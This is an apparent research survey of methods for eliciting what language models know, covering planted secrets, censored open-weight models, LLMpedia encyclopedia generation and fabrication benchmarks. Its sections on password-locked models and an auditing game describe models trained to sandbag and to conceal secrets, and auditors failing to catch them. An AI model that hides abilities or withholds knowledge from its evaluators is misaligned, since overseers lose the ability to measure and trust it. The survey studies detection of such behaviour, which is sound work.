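Sharpening a model's output distribution by raising probabilities to a power can make its jokes worse and its mathematics better. Many jokes are acceptable, so favoring the most typical one loses good alternatives. A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, so sharpening helps if the model's more probable solutions tend to be right and hurts when a wrong solution is more probable.

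Sharpening may add little when the task is recalling a name, even though that task, like the mathematics, has one right answer. In *Inside-Out*, choosing the most probable sampled answer, which is close to sharpening without limit, gained only about a point over picking the most probable token at each step. In a short answer, a promising first token has little room to lead to a poor continuation. When the model gives a wrong name more probability than the right one, sharpening makes the error more frequent, whereas a different prompt can change which name is more probable.

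## Models trained to withhold what they know

When a prompt fails to elicit a fact, an experimenter can rarely be sure that the model knew it. Experimenters can avoid this problem by training a model to use a fact while refusing to state it. They then know the right answer and can score each elicitation method by how often it uncovers the secret.

### Three planted secrets

Cywiński and colleagues trained three kinds of model to keep secrets. The secret-word model gives hints about a word such as "gold" but never says it. The word was absent from the 300 training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the clues. The gender model likewise inferred its user's gender from 500 answers that suited only men or only women. The hidden-constraint model receives an instruction, such as to reply in Polish, written in Base64, a standard text encoding, and follows it but refuses to reveal it.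 Because that secret is in the prompt, only the other two models test knowledge stored in the model's weights.

A smaller language model acted as the auditor. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for and showed it one exchange with the model keeping the secret. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the constraint. For the constraint, GPT-4 rated how similar the best guess was to the real instruction. Depending on the method, the auditor also saw either words and concepts read from the secret-keeping model's internal states or a second reply obtained with a different framing. In one framing, the researchers wrote the opening words of the model's answer. In another, the model wrote the user's next message instead of its own. The table shows the results for questions that asked for the secret outright.

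| What the auditor received | Secret word | User's gender | Hidden constraint (similarity, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary reply | 1.1% | 50.5% | 13.4 |
| Plus the best internal method for that secret | 4.1% | 87.0% | 52.2 |
| Plus an answer with its opening supplied | 4.3% | 95.5% | 95.9 |
| Plus a message written as the user | 7.2% | 97.7% | 96.8 |

The two framing changes beat every internal method and worked almost every time for two of the secrets. The gender figures are averages over models trained on male users and models trained on female users, so a framing that always produced the same gender would have scored only 50%.

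No method worked well for eliciting the secret word. When given the opening of its response, the model usually named a wrong word but sometimes gave the right one in another language. Cywiński and colleagues suspect that training suppressed the English word but left the concept intact.

The gender model's results depended heavily on the choice of opening. Ten openings with nearly the same meaning scored between 45% and 88% on a separate validation set, and five were within seven points of chance. The researchers used the best one in the main test. They could identify it because they already had the answers, as did Jiang and colleagues when they selected prompts for BERT. An auditor who didn't know the secret might well have picked one of the openings that failed.

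### Direct and indirect questions

Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the internal methods did worse because a model can refuse a direct question without recalling its secret, leaving no trace of the secret in its internal states. A reader asked whether indirect questions, which the model could answer only by using the secret, would solve this problem. The researchers agreed that such questions should be especially effective at making the model recall the secret, and pointed out that their standard test prompts, such as requests for a hint, already worked partly in this way. But they thought that rewording a direct question to make the model recall the secret first would unfairly favor the internal methods.

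The secret-word results fit this explanation. When the model gave hints, the auditor guessed the word 42% of the time from the hints alone and about 85% with the best internal methods. With direct questions, the internal methods never exceeded 4.1%. The gender results don't fit, because the best internal method did about as well on direct questions (87%) as on ordinary health and lifestyle questions (85%). The researchers read that model's internal states at words such as "I" and "my" in the user's question, where the model may represent the user's gender whether or not it then refuses.

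### Censored models as a natural test

Researchers plant secrets in models through brief extra training, and real concealment may work differently. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies concealment that was not created for research. Chinese developers train their open-weight models to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The models often give false answers or refuse to answer, but they occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge.

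The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 such subjects and kept those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, using 90 of them in the final test. They scored refusals higher than falsehoods, so the selection favored questions that drew false answers. For the answer key, they collected over 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model of similar ability, and had a different model check them. They then recorded which of these facts each answer stated and which it contradicted.

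The most relevant framing is plain continuation, in which the model continues a text presented without any chat format. The table compares it with ordinary questions and with a prompt that places 16 truthfully answered questions on unrelated topics before the question being tested.

| Model and framing | Listed facts stated | Answers contradicting a listed fact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, plain question | 44.9% | 36.6% |
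| Plain continuation | 53.5% | 16.9% |
| Sixteen earlier answers | 72.3% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, plain question | 14.1% | 45.4% |
| Plain continuation | 29.2% | 29.4% |
| Sixteen earlier answers | 33.7% | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, plain question | 14.8% | 37.6% |
| Plain continuation | 61.8% | 5.6% |
| Sixteen earlier answers | 74.4% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, plain question | 25.4% | 43.8% |
| Plain continuation | 52.6% | 13.8% |
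| Sixteen earlier answers | 45.2% | 31.0% |

With plain continuation, all four models made more true statements, and fewer answers contained a contradiction. DeepSeek-R1 stated more than three in five of the listed facts, up from about one in seven. For comparison, GPT-4.1-mini stated 82% of the facts when asked normally, and 3.9% of its answers contained a contradiction.

The contradiction rate understates the number of false statements because it leaves out any that don't conflict with a listed fact, such as an invented date or victim that the list doesn't cover. Casademunt and colleagues also note that the continuations often included falsehoods presented as what a censored model would say.

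The gain from plain continuation can't all come from dropping the chat format, because the text also attributed what followed to an unbiased speaker. Assigning a role alone did much less. With the best of five system prompts, which told Qwen3-VL-8B to act as a neutral encyclopedia, the share of facts it stated rose only from 14.1% to 17.3%, and its refusals doubled from 17.6% to 35.4%. This is the study's closest test of requesting encyclopedia text, and the result agrees with the weak results for personas on ordinary factual questions. The earlier answers may not have worked by setting an honest example, since replacing them with random chat exchanges also made the model noticeably more truthful.

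Getting a model to stop refusing does not make it truthful. In a third-party version of Qwen3-VL-8B edited to remove its tendency to refuse, refusals almost disappeared and the share of facts stated rose to 24.5%, but the share of answers with a contradiction also rose, from 45.4% to 57.8%.

Repeating the plain question helped some models more than others. A fact counted as recovered if ten pooled answers to a question stated it more often than they contradicted it. Plain questions recovered 69% of the facts from Qwen3-32B but only 26% from DeepSeek-R1, while plain continuation recovered 85% and 87%. For DeepSeek-R1, ten answers to the plain question recovered much less than one answer under a better framing.

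### Did the censored models know the facts?

Further training provides the best evidence that these models know the facts they withhold. Casademunt and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on examples of honest behavior unrelated to the censored subjects. Over ten answers, the share of facts the model recovered rose from 26% to 73%. The training examples contained none of these facts, so the model must have stored them already or inferred them from the questions.

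Qwen3-32B could also recognize many of its own falsehoods. When shown its answers as if another model had written them, it flagged 81% of the untruthful ones and 8% of the truthful ones. The researchers excluded answers that were hard to classify, which made the task easier, but a model that believed its own false answers would not do this well.

It is harder to rule out that the models inferred some of the facts rather than recalling them. A question about why a dissident was detained implies that the detention happened, and a model that had only become more critical of the Chinese government could state some of the listed facts without having learned them. As with the invented Manchester club, an experimenter could check by asking about detentions and crackdowns that never took place. If the same framings produced equally confident accounts of those, the scores would overstate what the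 models knew.

### Deliberate underperformance

The same approach can test whether a model is hiding an ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do well only when the prompt contains a password. The training data combine two sets of examples,

$$D = \{(x,\, y) : y \sim \pi_{\text{weak}}(x)\} \;\cup\; \{(\text{password} + x,\, y) : y \sim \pi_{\text{strong}}(x)\}$$

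where $x$ is a task, $\pi_{\text{weak}}$ is a much weaker model and $\pi_{\text{strong}}$ is a strong one. Without the password, the locked model imitates the weak model's answers. The experimenter can use the password to measure the hidden ability, then see how much of it someone without the password can recover.

Greenblatt and colleagues concentrated on further training because prompting was already known to be unreliable. On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, training on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries little information. Training on one ability could also unlock others, even those locked with a different password. Training on demonstrations that were often wrong recovered less, no matter how many the researchers used.

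*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners to detect sandbagging, which means performing below one's real ability in a test. One team prepared five models, including two sandbaggers based on Llama-3.3-70B that imitated a model with 8 billion weights. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It could read outputs, try prompts and examine internal states, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five correctly. It was suspicious of all three honest models and recommended only one model for deployment, a sandbagger called Cedar.

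The second team's difficulty came largely from its reliance on prompting. It looked for prompts that raised a model's scores by a surprising amount, but honest models often improved as much as the sandbaggers or more, sometimes when the prompt included irrelevant text such as Bible verses. Cedar gained less than one of the honest models did. Whether or not rewording the prompt raised a model's scores, the team therefore learned little about whether it was holding back.

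In a second phase, the team could train the models. Training Cedar on one correct solution to a task raised its scores above those it reached with its password. The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on a set of computer-security puzzles, and the team ran out of time to train it on them. When the researchers did so after the contest, its score rose by about 35 points.

That gain is suspiciously large. A simple way to score elicitation is the share of the hidden performance that it recovers,

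$$R = \frac{\text{score after elicitation} - \text{ordinary score}}{\text{score with the password} - \text{ordinary score}}$$

The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points and the best prompt raised it by 8, so prompting recovered roughly 60% of the hidden performance. Training recovered about 270%, so it did more than undo the sandbagging. It may have taught Oak the task or brought out ability that even the password did not. Honest models also improved with training, in one case by 10 points on difficult science questions. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves it had just seen.

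Taylor and colleagues conclude that further training is better at removing underperformance than at detecting it, and recommend that developers train models on the kind of task an evaluation uses before relying on its results. Training on other tasks helped with Cedar, a model that underperformed broadly, but not with Oak. Supplying the start of an answer requires no training, but in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) it recovered only part of the suppressed ability.

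### How far this resembles ordinary omission

We can learn little from these models about facts that a model omits only because nobody asked, since a direct question is enough to elicit those. They are more comparable to models that fail to recall a fact, but there are signs that suppression is a different problem. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, thinking recovered many of the facts that models could not recall directly. In Qwen3-32B, however, it made almost no difference to the honesty of answers on censored subjects. Thinking can help a model recall a fact, but apparently does little when the model can already recall the fact and has learned to withhold it.

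Results on planted secrets don't predict very well which methods will work even on real concealment. Having the model write the user's message worked best on the planted secrets, but on the censored subjects it lowered the honesty scores of both Qwen3 models, because their continuations were either very short or led straight back to a censored answer. With the planted secrets, the auditor also knew that there was a secret and what kind it was, which ordinary users don't know.

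Censored models are more realistic than models trained as test cases, because their developers trained them for real use. But a framing that gets DeepSeek-R1 to discuss Tiananmen Square may be lifting a restriction that does not exist for the Boardwalk. An experimenter could test this on the same models by adding matched questions on uncensored history and comparing plain continuation with plain questions on both sets. If continuation helped only on the censored subjects, the gain would be evidence about censorship, not about recall in general.

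## Writing an encyclopedia from a model's memory

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers chose which facts to test, so the results don't cover facts that no researcher thought of. Another approach is to have the model choose the subjects and write down what it knows about each one.

Roi Cohen and colleagues introduced recursive elicitation in 2023, in *Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*. In this method, a model gives facts about one subject, the names in those facts become new subjects, and the process repeats. In 2025, Yujia Hu and colleagues used it to build GPTKB, a collection of about 100 million facts, each reduced to a subject, a relation and an object. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had models write whole encyclopedia articles instead. Three models wrote the roughly 1.3 million articles in their collection, LLMpedia, using only the knowledge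 stored in the models' parameters.

### From one article to a million

The main run starts with an article on Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who led his country's wartime research and imagined the memex, a desk for storing and linking documents. Before writing an article, the model lists section headings that suit the subject. The headings for Bush began with "Early Life and Education", included "As We May Think and the Memex", named partly after his best-known essay, and ended with "Legacy and Influence".

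The model then writes the article under those headings. The prompt calls the model "an elite encyclopedia writer", sets a target of 716 words (the average length of a Wikipedia article), and requires links to other subjects. An article on a famous subject should have 50–100 links, and one on a lesser-known subject should have 15–30. Every link should be a proper name.

The required number of links may encourage fabrication. A model that has learned little about an obscure school except its location must still mention at least 15 named people, places or organizations. Under the standard instructions, the model should acknowledge uncertainty but cannot decline a subject.

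The links supply the next subjects. Software first merges names that differ only in details such as capitalization and drops any subject already on the list. The model then selects the remaining names that deserve an article. In the example from the Bush article, it should reject "engineer" and "History of Vannevar Bush" but accept "memex" and "Tufts University". Finally, the software converts each accepted name into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with those of the existing subjects. If two names are very close, the model decides whether they refer to the same thing, so that "United States" and "USA" share an article. The University of Oxford alone had 1,814 alternative names merged into it.

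New subjects go to the end of a queue, so the model covers everything linked from the Bush article first, then everything linked from those articles, and so on. GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, found 58 subjects one link from Bush, 2,344 at two links and 507,940 at five. About 1.5% of its 70.2 million links led to a new subject. When the run ended, six links from Bush, the software had processed the links from 16% of the subjects. The size of the collection therefore depends on where the researchers stopped and is not an estimate of how much the model knows.

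The project's website, LLMpedia, lists 1,009,139 articles by GPT-5-mini and about 120,000 each by Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The project's first technical account, from March 2026, gives the DeepSeek version as V3-0324, while the September paper and the website give V3.2. The later version is more likely. A picture caption in DeepSeek's article on Wikipedia (LLMpedia's *Wikipedia*) refers to the site's main page in April 2025, a month after V3-0324 came out, but this is weak evidence because a model can make up a date.

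### Checking articles claim by claim

A long article usually contains both true and false statements, so grading it as simply right or wrong is of little use. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, breaks a text into claims that each state one fact and reports the share that a reference source supports. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues built a similar system, SAFE, which runs web searches to check each claim.

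Saeed and Razniewski used the same general procedure on a sample of 2,010 subjects. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, extracted up to ten claims from each article, skipping opinions and hedged statements. Software retrieved evidence from Wikipedia or selected websites, and GPT-4.1-nano compared each claim with it.

A claim counts as supported if the evidence states or implies it, and as refuted only if the evidence contradicts it. Otherwise it is unverifiable. Suppose an article says a school was founded in 1920. A source that dates the founding to 1850 refutes the claim, but a source that mentions only the school's location leaves it unverifiable. FActScore has only two labels, so it would count the claim as unsupported in both cases.

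The software searched for evidence using only the subject's name, so that an article's wording could not influence which evidence turned up. A search for the full claim might find a page that repeats the same mistake. But searching by name can miss evidence on other pages, whether it supports or contradicts a claim. For example, an article about the Boardwalk club might state that Oasis played its first concert there. If Wikipedia's page on the club left this out, the claim would be unverifiable even if the page on Oasis included it.

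The next table shows the results for GPT-5-mini. The last three columns cover only subjects that have a Wikipedia page.

| Articles | Subjects with a Wikipedia page | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link from Bush | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Two links | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| Three links | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| Four links | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
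| Five links | 55.5% | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| Six links | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample of 1,000 | 56.7% | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

The supported share falls from 94.0% at one link from Bush to 56.0% at six. The first row covers only ten articles, but the share also falls sharply between two links and six, and those two rows cover 286 subjects. Claims that could be confirmed or refuted using Wikipedia were almost always right. Precision, the supported share of claims that were either supported or refuted, averaged 97.1% in the random sample and was 96.5% at six links.

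### What the unverifiable claims could be

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that a model's main failure in long texts is "silence, not error". The word "silence" is confusing here, because the model made all of these claims and Wikipedia lacked the information. The audit doesn't count facts the model left out, so it can't show how often a model fails to mention something it knows.

The second half, that the failure is not error, doesn't follow from the results either. If $v$ is the share of unverifiable claims that are true, the true share of all claims in the random sample is

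$$T = 0.684 + 0.305\,v$$

The share of claims that are true could therefore be anywhere from 68.4% to 98.9%, or about 84% if half of the unverifiable claims are true. The range is much wider for obscure subjects, going from 94–98% at one link from Bush to 56–99% at six. Accuracy might barely change with distance from Bush, or it might fall by about 40 points.

The refuted rate can stay near 1% even if the model is inventing more, because most fabrications about obscure people will count as unverifiable. If a model invents a prize for a minor architect, for example, no encyclopedia is likely to mention that she never won it.

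In the abstract of their September paper, Saeed and Razniewski concede that the unverifiable claims may be "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination", and that the evidence does not show which. Later in the paper, they write that the model does not assert more falsehoods further from the seed, but they cannot know this if the evidence does not distinguish knowledge from hallucination.

Some claims marked unverifiable are true. In GPT-5-mini's article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and left six unverifiable, but other websites supported five of those six. This single example was chosen for a demonstration, and the conference is unusually well documented online. In a separate test on 1,000 subjects with heavily edited Wikipedia articles, 23.0% of claims were unverifiable using the websites, compared with 13.3%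 using Wikipedia.

The 97.1% precision probably doesn't apply to the unverifiable claims. Facts that appear in Wikipedia also tend to appear elsewhere in a model's training text, so the model has had more chances to learn them. People could estimate $v$ directly by searching books, archives and local newspapers for a few hundred randomly chosen unverifiable claims. Other tests need no outside evidence, such as checking whether a model repeats a claim when asked again.

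### Subjects outside Wikipedia

The 68.4% figure excludes the 433 subjects in the random sample that have no Wikipedia page. The researchers searched other websites for these subjects, preferring sources such as universities, museums and news agencies, and found usable evidence for 311. This evidence supported 57.6% of the claims in those articles, refuted 0.6% and left 41.8% unverifiable. The other 122 articles were not audited. If all articles are weighted equally and the unaudited ones count as unsupported, the two audits together confirmed about 57% of the claims in the random sample.

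Some of the 122 unaudited subjects may not exist. Saeed and Razniewski warn that the process can invent subjects, and that "a page's presence is not evidence its subject exists". The filtering may not catch them, because the same model is used to generate names and to select which ones get articles. An article on an invented subject can introduce more of them, since it must contain at least 15 links. The process can also merge two real subjects with the same name, such as the German city of Dresden and the town of Dresden in Maine.

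Leaving out articles with no usable evidence makes the published rates look better than they would for the whole collection. An article about an invented person is less likely to have usable evidence than one about a real person, so the audit is more likely to skip it.

### Errors in the audit

A human expert reviewed GPT-4.1-nano's verdicts on 99 claims that the model had compared with Wikipedia, 33 for each verdict. The expert agreed with 29 of the "supported" verdicts, 27 of the "refuted" ones and 31 of the "unverifiable" ones. The researchers argue that the disagreements largely cancel out, because the expert counted 37 claims as supported, close to the model's 33.

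They cancel out only because the sample has equal numbers of each verdict. In the actual audit, supported claims outnumber refuted ones by more than fifty to one. The expert's totals imply that all eight disputed claims from the refuted and unverifiable groups should have been supported. With the proportions from the random sample, the corrected supported share is

$$0.684 \times \tfrac{29}{33} + 0.012 \times \tfrac{6}{33} + 0.305 \times \tfrac{2}{33} \approx 0.62$$

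This lowers the supported share by about six points. The estimate is rough because it depends on one expert's judgment of a few dozen claims, and no second expert reviewed them to measure disagreement. The published totals also contain a mistake, because the expert could not have agreed with 27 "refuted" verdicts while counting only 24 refuted claims in all.

A preliminary experiment gives another reason to doubt the low refuted rate. GPT-5-mini wrote 5,000 articles with the same settings as in the main run, and GPT-4.1-nano checked 500 of them against full Wikipedia pages. It refuted 4.5% of the claims and left only 6.0% unverifiable. A smaller collection stays closer to the well-known subjects around Bush, which could explain why fewer claims were unverifiable, but not why the refuted rate was more than twice the highest rate at any distance in the main audit. GPT-4.1-nano may have had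 more evidence to read in the preliminary experiment and so found contradictions it would otherwise have missed. If so, some of the unverifiable claims in the main audit were false, and Wikipedia could have refuted them.

### The comparison with exam scores

Saeed and Razniewski point out that 68.4% is more than 21 points below leading models' scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. They blame the difference on availability bias, a term the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used in 1973 for the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A benchmark contains only the questions its creators thought to ask, so a model can score well on it while much of its knowledge remains untested.

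This is a reasonable criticism of benchmarks, but the 21-point gap does not measure the bias. MMLU answers are either right or wrong, while LLMpedia puts some claims in a third category, and the comparison counts all of those as failures. Without them, precision is 97.1%, higher than the MMLU scores. A model that knows nothing can also score about 25% on MMLU by guessing. The 90% MMLU figure is for leading models in general, not GPT-5-mini.

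The project page *LLMpedia*, from the researchers' institute ScaDS.AI, makes the comparison even less precise by giving a single score of about 90% for "MMLU / HLE". HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a much harder test, created because models were already scoring above 90% on exams like MMLU. The page also puts the supported share at 74.7%, apparently from an earlier version of the audit, and the gap at 15.3 points.

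In LLMpedia, the model chooses both the subjects and what to write about them, so it can leave out facts it hasn't learned. This selection alone may give it higher accuracy than a model that has to answer fixed questions.

The study has no matching set of chat questions, which is its main gap as a test of what encyclopedia framing adds. GPT-5-mini might have stated most of the supported claims if asked plain questions. To find out, the researchers could turn each claim into a question and count how many the model gets wrong. This test alone would favor the articles, because it would include only facts the articles stated correctly. A fair comparison would also start with facts the model gives in answer to plain questions and check how many appear in its articles. The researchers suggest using both methods on the same subjects in future work.

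The model also writes only one article per subject, at zero temperature. Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge that a fact missing from that article may still be in the model's weights. More articles on each subject, perhaps with different headings, could bring out more of what the model knows.

### Fact sheets, thinking and personas

The preliminary experiment also tested different ways of writing the articles. In one, GPT-5-mini wrote a fact sheet about the subject before writing the article. In another, it used the low thinking setting instead of the minimal one. The table shows the results with the standard prompt, based on 500 articles per version.

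| Method | Precision | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal thinking | 94.7% | 89.5% | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| Low thinking | 90.7% | 84.6% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| Minimal thinking, fact sheet first | 96.2% | 93.0% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| Low thinking, fact sheet first | 93.9% | 89.3% | 5.5% | 5.2% |

The fact sheet improved every measure at both thinking settings. This fits the earlier evidence that writing related facts first helps a model recall others, although the model may also just stay closer to what it knows best. The researchers left this step out of the main run because it increased the writing cost by about a third, roughly $850 per million articles. So GPT-5-mini could probably write more accurate articles than those in the published audit.

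More thinking lowered precision by 4 points without the fact sheet and by 2.3 points with it. It also lowered precision in both versions of a second prompt, which asked the model to rate its confidence in each link. The researchers believe that longer thinking led GPT-5-mini to add speculative details. Earlier studies by Gekhman and colleagues and by Calderon and colleagues found that thinking improved recall, but their questions each asked for a specific fact, whereas a model writing an article can choose how much detail to include.

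Thinking may also have led the model to add true details, but the audit takes at most ten claims from each article, so it can't show whether the number of true facts increased. The experiment also compared only the minimal and low settings, so the result may not apply to longer thinking.

In another set of experiments, the models wrote about ancient Babylon, the US civil rights movement and Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia with a left-leaning, conservative or scientifically neutral persona. The personas changed the wording most clearly on contested subjects. On Dutch colonization, left-leaning articles used 5.6 more words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" per 1,000 words than conservative ones did. Precision differed by at most 3.6 points between personas for any given model and topic.

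Saeed and Razniewski conclude that a persona changes what an article emphasizes but not how accurate it is. Their precision figures support this only for claims that could be checked against Wikipedia. The share of unverifiable claims varied more between personas. In DeepSeek's articles on Babylon, it was 33.5% with the neutral persona and about 20% with each of the others. The persona also affected which subjects the model wrote about, so the neutral persona's higher share may come from more obscure subjects rather than less accurate writing.

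### Three models, few shared subjects

All three models started with Vannevar Bush, but their collections soon diverged. Of about 120,000 subjects compared from each model, 20,417 appeared in all three collections. That is about 17% of each model's subjects, and 7.3% of the distinct subjects across the three collections.

The researchers take the small overlap as evidence that the models know different things, and cite earlier tests of repeated runs to argue that it is not due to chance. But the overlap also depends on when the runs stopped, because DeepSeek and Llama each still had more than 250,000 subjects waiting for an article. The links each model chose early determined which subjects it reached first, so a missing article doesn't show that a model knew nothing about the subject.

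All three models did better on shared subjects, which are probably better known. GPT-5-mini's supported share was 88.6% on a sample of these subjects and 78.6% on a sample from its own 120,000. Llama's shares were 79.1% and 64.5%. Precision fell by no more than 1.1 points for any model, so most of the difference again came from unverifiable claims.

### The comparison with Grokipedia

Grokipedia is an AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. The researchers compared its articles with GPT-5-mini's on 1,000 of Wikipedia's most edited subjects. Wikipedia supported 86.0% of the claims in GPT-5-mini's articles and refuted 0.8%, compared with 79.1% and 1.8% for Grokipedia's.

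Grokipedia's wording was nevertheless much closer to Wikipedia's than GPT-5-mini's was, scoring 0.493 against 0.256 on a measure of shared vocabulary where identical texts score 1. The researchers conclude that similarity to Wikipedia is a poor guide to accuracy. Weller and colleagues had found fewer hallucinations in answers that quoted Wikipedia more, but those answers came from a model's memory. xAI has not published how it produces Grokipedia. Some articles show traces of search tools, and one combines the lives of three men named Martin Schmidt, so the system probably retrieves documents and sometimes confuses their subjects.

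Length may also explain part of the difference in accuracy. Grokipedia's articles averaged 7,376 words and GPT-5-mini's 2,016, but the audit took at most ten claims from each article. A longer article has room for more minor details, which Wikipedia is less likely to cover. When the researchers used other websites as evidence, GPT-5-mini's lead in supported claims shrank from 6.9 points to 2.9.

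## Telling recalled facts from invented ones

Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted about 30% of the claims in GPT-5-mini's articles, so a reader still has to work out which of these the model learned and which it made up. The genre makes this harder because encyclopedia writers assume the subject exists, state names and dates flatly, and rarely say that something is unknown. Asking for an encyclopedia entry may bring out both more facts and more fabrications.

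### Questions about things that do not exist

Fabrication can be measured by asking a model about something that does not exist, because any specific statement about it must be made up. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 names for nonexistent things by recombining parts of real names. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and pieces of real event names became the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text. They then asked models whether the thing existed, or asked a question that assumed it did, such as what the name meant. They counted every answer as a fabrication unless the model declined.

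The six models that answered the full set fabricated an average of 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed and 33.4% when asked what it meant. Averaged over all questions, the rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The table shows fabrication rates for four models on smaller subsets, where "entities" are mostly events and creative works.

| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Entities: does it exist? | Entities: what does it refer to? |
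|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 47.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low thinking | 4.1% | 54.8% | 4.7% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 29.3% | 28.6% |

GPT-OSS-20B rejected about 95% of the invented names when asked directly, but explained more than half of them when the question assumed they were real. The model's ability to reject invented names evidently has little effect unless the question raises the issue of whether they are real. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same gap for terms but not for entities, where it accepted nearly 30% of the names with either type of question.

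These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Some of the names may also belong to real things missing from the text collection. Human raters found the invented entities as plausible as rare real ones but less specific, and a vague name like "Dock Hill miners' strike" could easily fit a real event.

A low fabrication rate alone doesn't make a model reliable. The models that declined most often in this test also tended to decline more often on common, real subjects, so an experimenter needs real names as controls as well as invented ones. Jung and Gonen also read 64 answers in which a model had declined and found that 11 contained a false statement about something related.

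The invented names are useful mainly as a stand-in for obscure real subjects, where answers are hard to check. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented names correlated at 0.755 with the rate for rare real names, but at only 0.322 with the rate for common ones.

Jung and Gonen asked short questions, so their rates may not apply to whole articles. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, come closer to testing the effect of genre, although they studied programming. They gave 17 open-weight models 270 requests that no honest answer could fulfill, many of them naming software packages that don't exist. Asked how to use an invented package called dotenv-vault-lite, DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip.

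Each request appeared in one of ten framings. Models fabricated 64% of the time when the request was for an example for internal documentation, compared with 44% when it was framed as a quick question and 43% when the writer claimed to be learning the language. The 21-point gap between the documentation and learner framings has a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 34 points. Because each request had only one framing, some of the gap may come from differences between the requests themselves, but the order of the framings stayed the same after the researchers controlled for the type of request.

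Documentation doesn't seem to be special, since prompts about modernizing a service (63%) and prompts that simply set a task (61%) did about as badly. Dasu and colleagues think that models fabricate more when a request sounds like work that someone has already approved. An instruction to write the encyclopedia entry on a subject also sounds like approved work.

Some genres also require details that a model would otherwise leave out. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, had ten models discuss academic topics with and without a request for references. None of the 3,030 responses written without the request contained a formal reference. When asked for references, the models produced tens of thousands, and software could not confidently match 42% of them to a real publication. Naser concludes that the prompt induces the fabrication. That is true of references, but a model that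 cites nothing may still invent other details.

### Why models guess instead of declining

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that base models fabricate because some facts follow no pattern. Nothing about a person's name predicts their birthday, so a model that hasn't learned the date can only produce a plausible one. They show that if a base model's probabilities roughly match its training text, its error rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

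Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer is right with probability $p$, its expected score is $p$ for guessing and zero for declining, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever $p > 0$. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for declining and one gave partial credit.

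They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs three points (the paper misprints this as two). A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2.

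Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it fabricated less. Grading also can't be the whole explanation, because the developers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B compete on much the same benchmarks, yet Gemma fabricated ten times as often in Jung and Gonen's test.

The proposal also requires a model to take into account how likely its answer is to be right. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different dates, all wrong.

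### Agreement across fresh samples

The disagreement between those dates would have warned a user who didn't know the right one. If a model has learned a fact, its samples should mostly agree, while a fabricated detail should change from one sample to the next. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a score. They sampled ten answers to a question and grouped those with the same meaning, using another language model to check whether each of two answers implied the other. If $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability of meaning $c$ given the prompt $x$, the semantic entropy is

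$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

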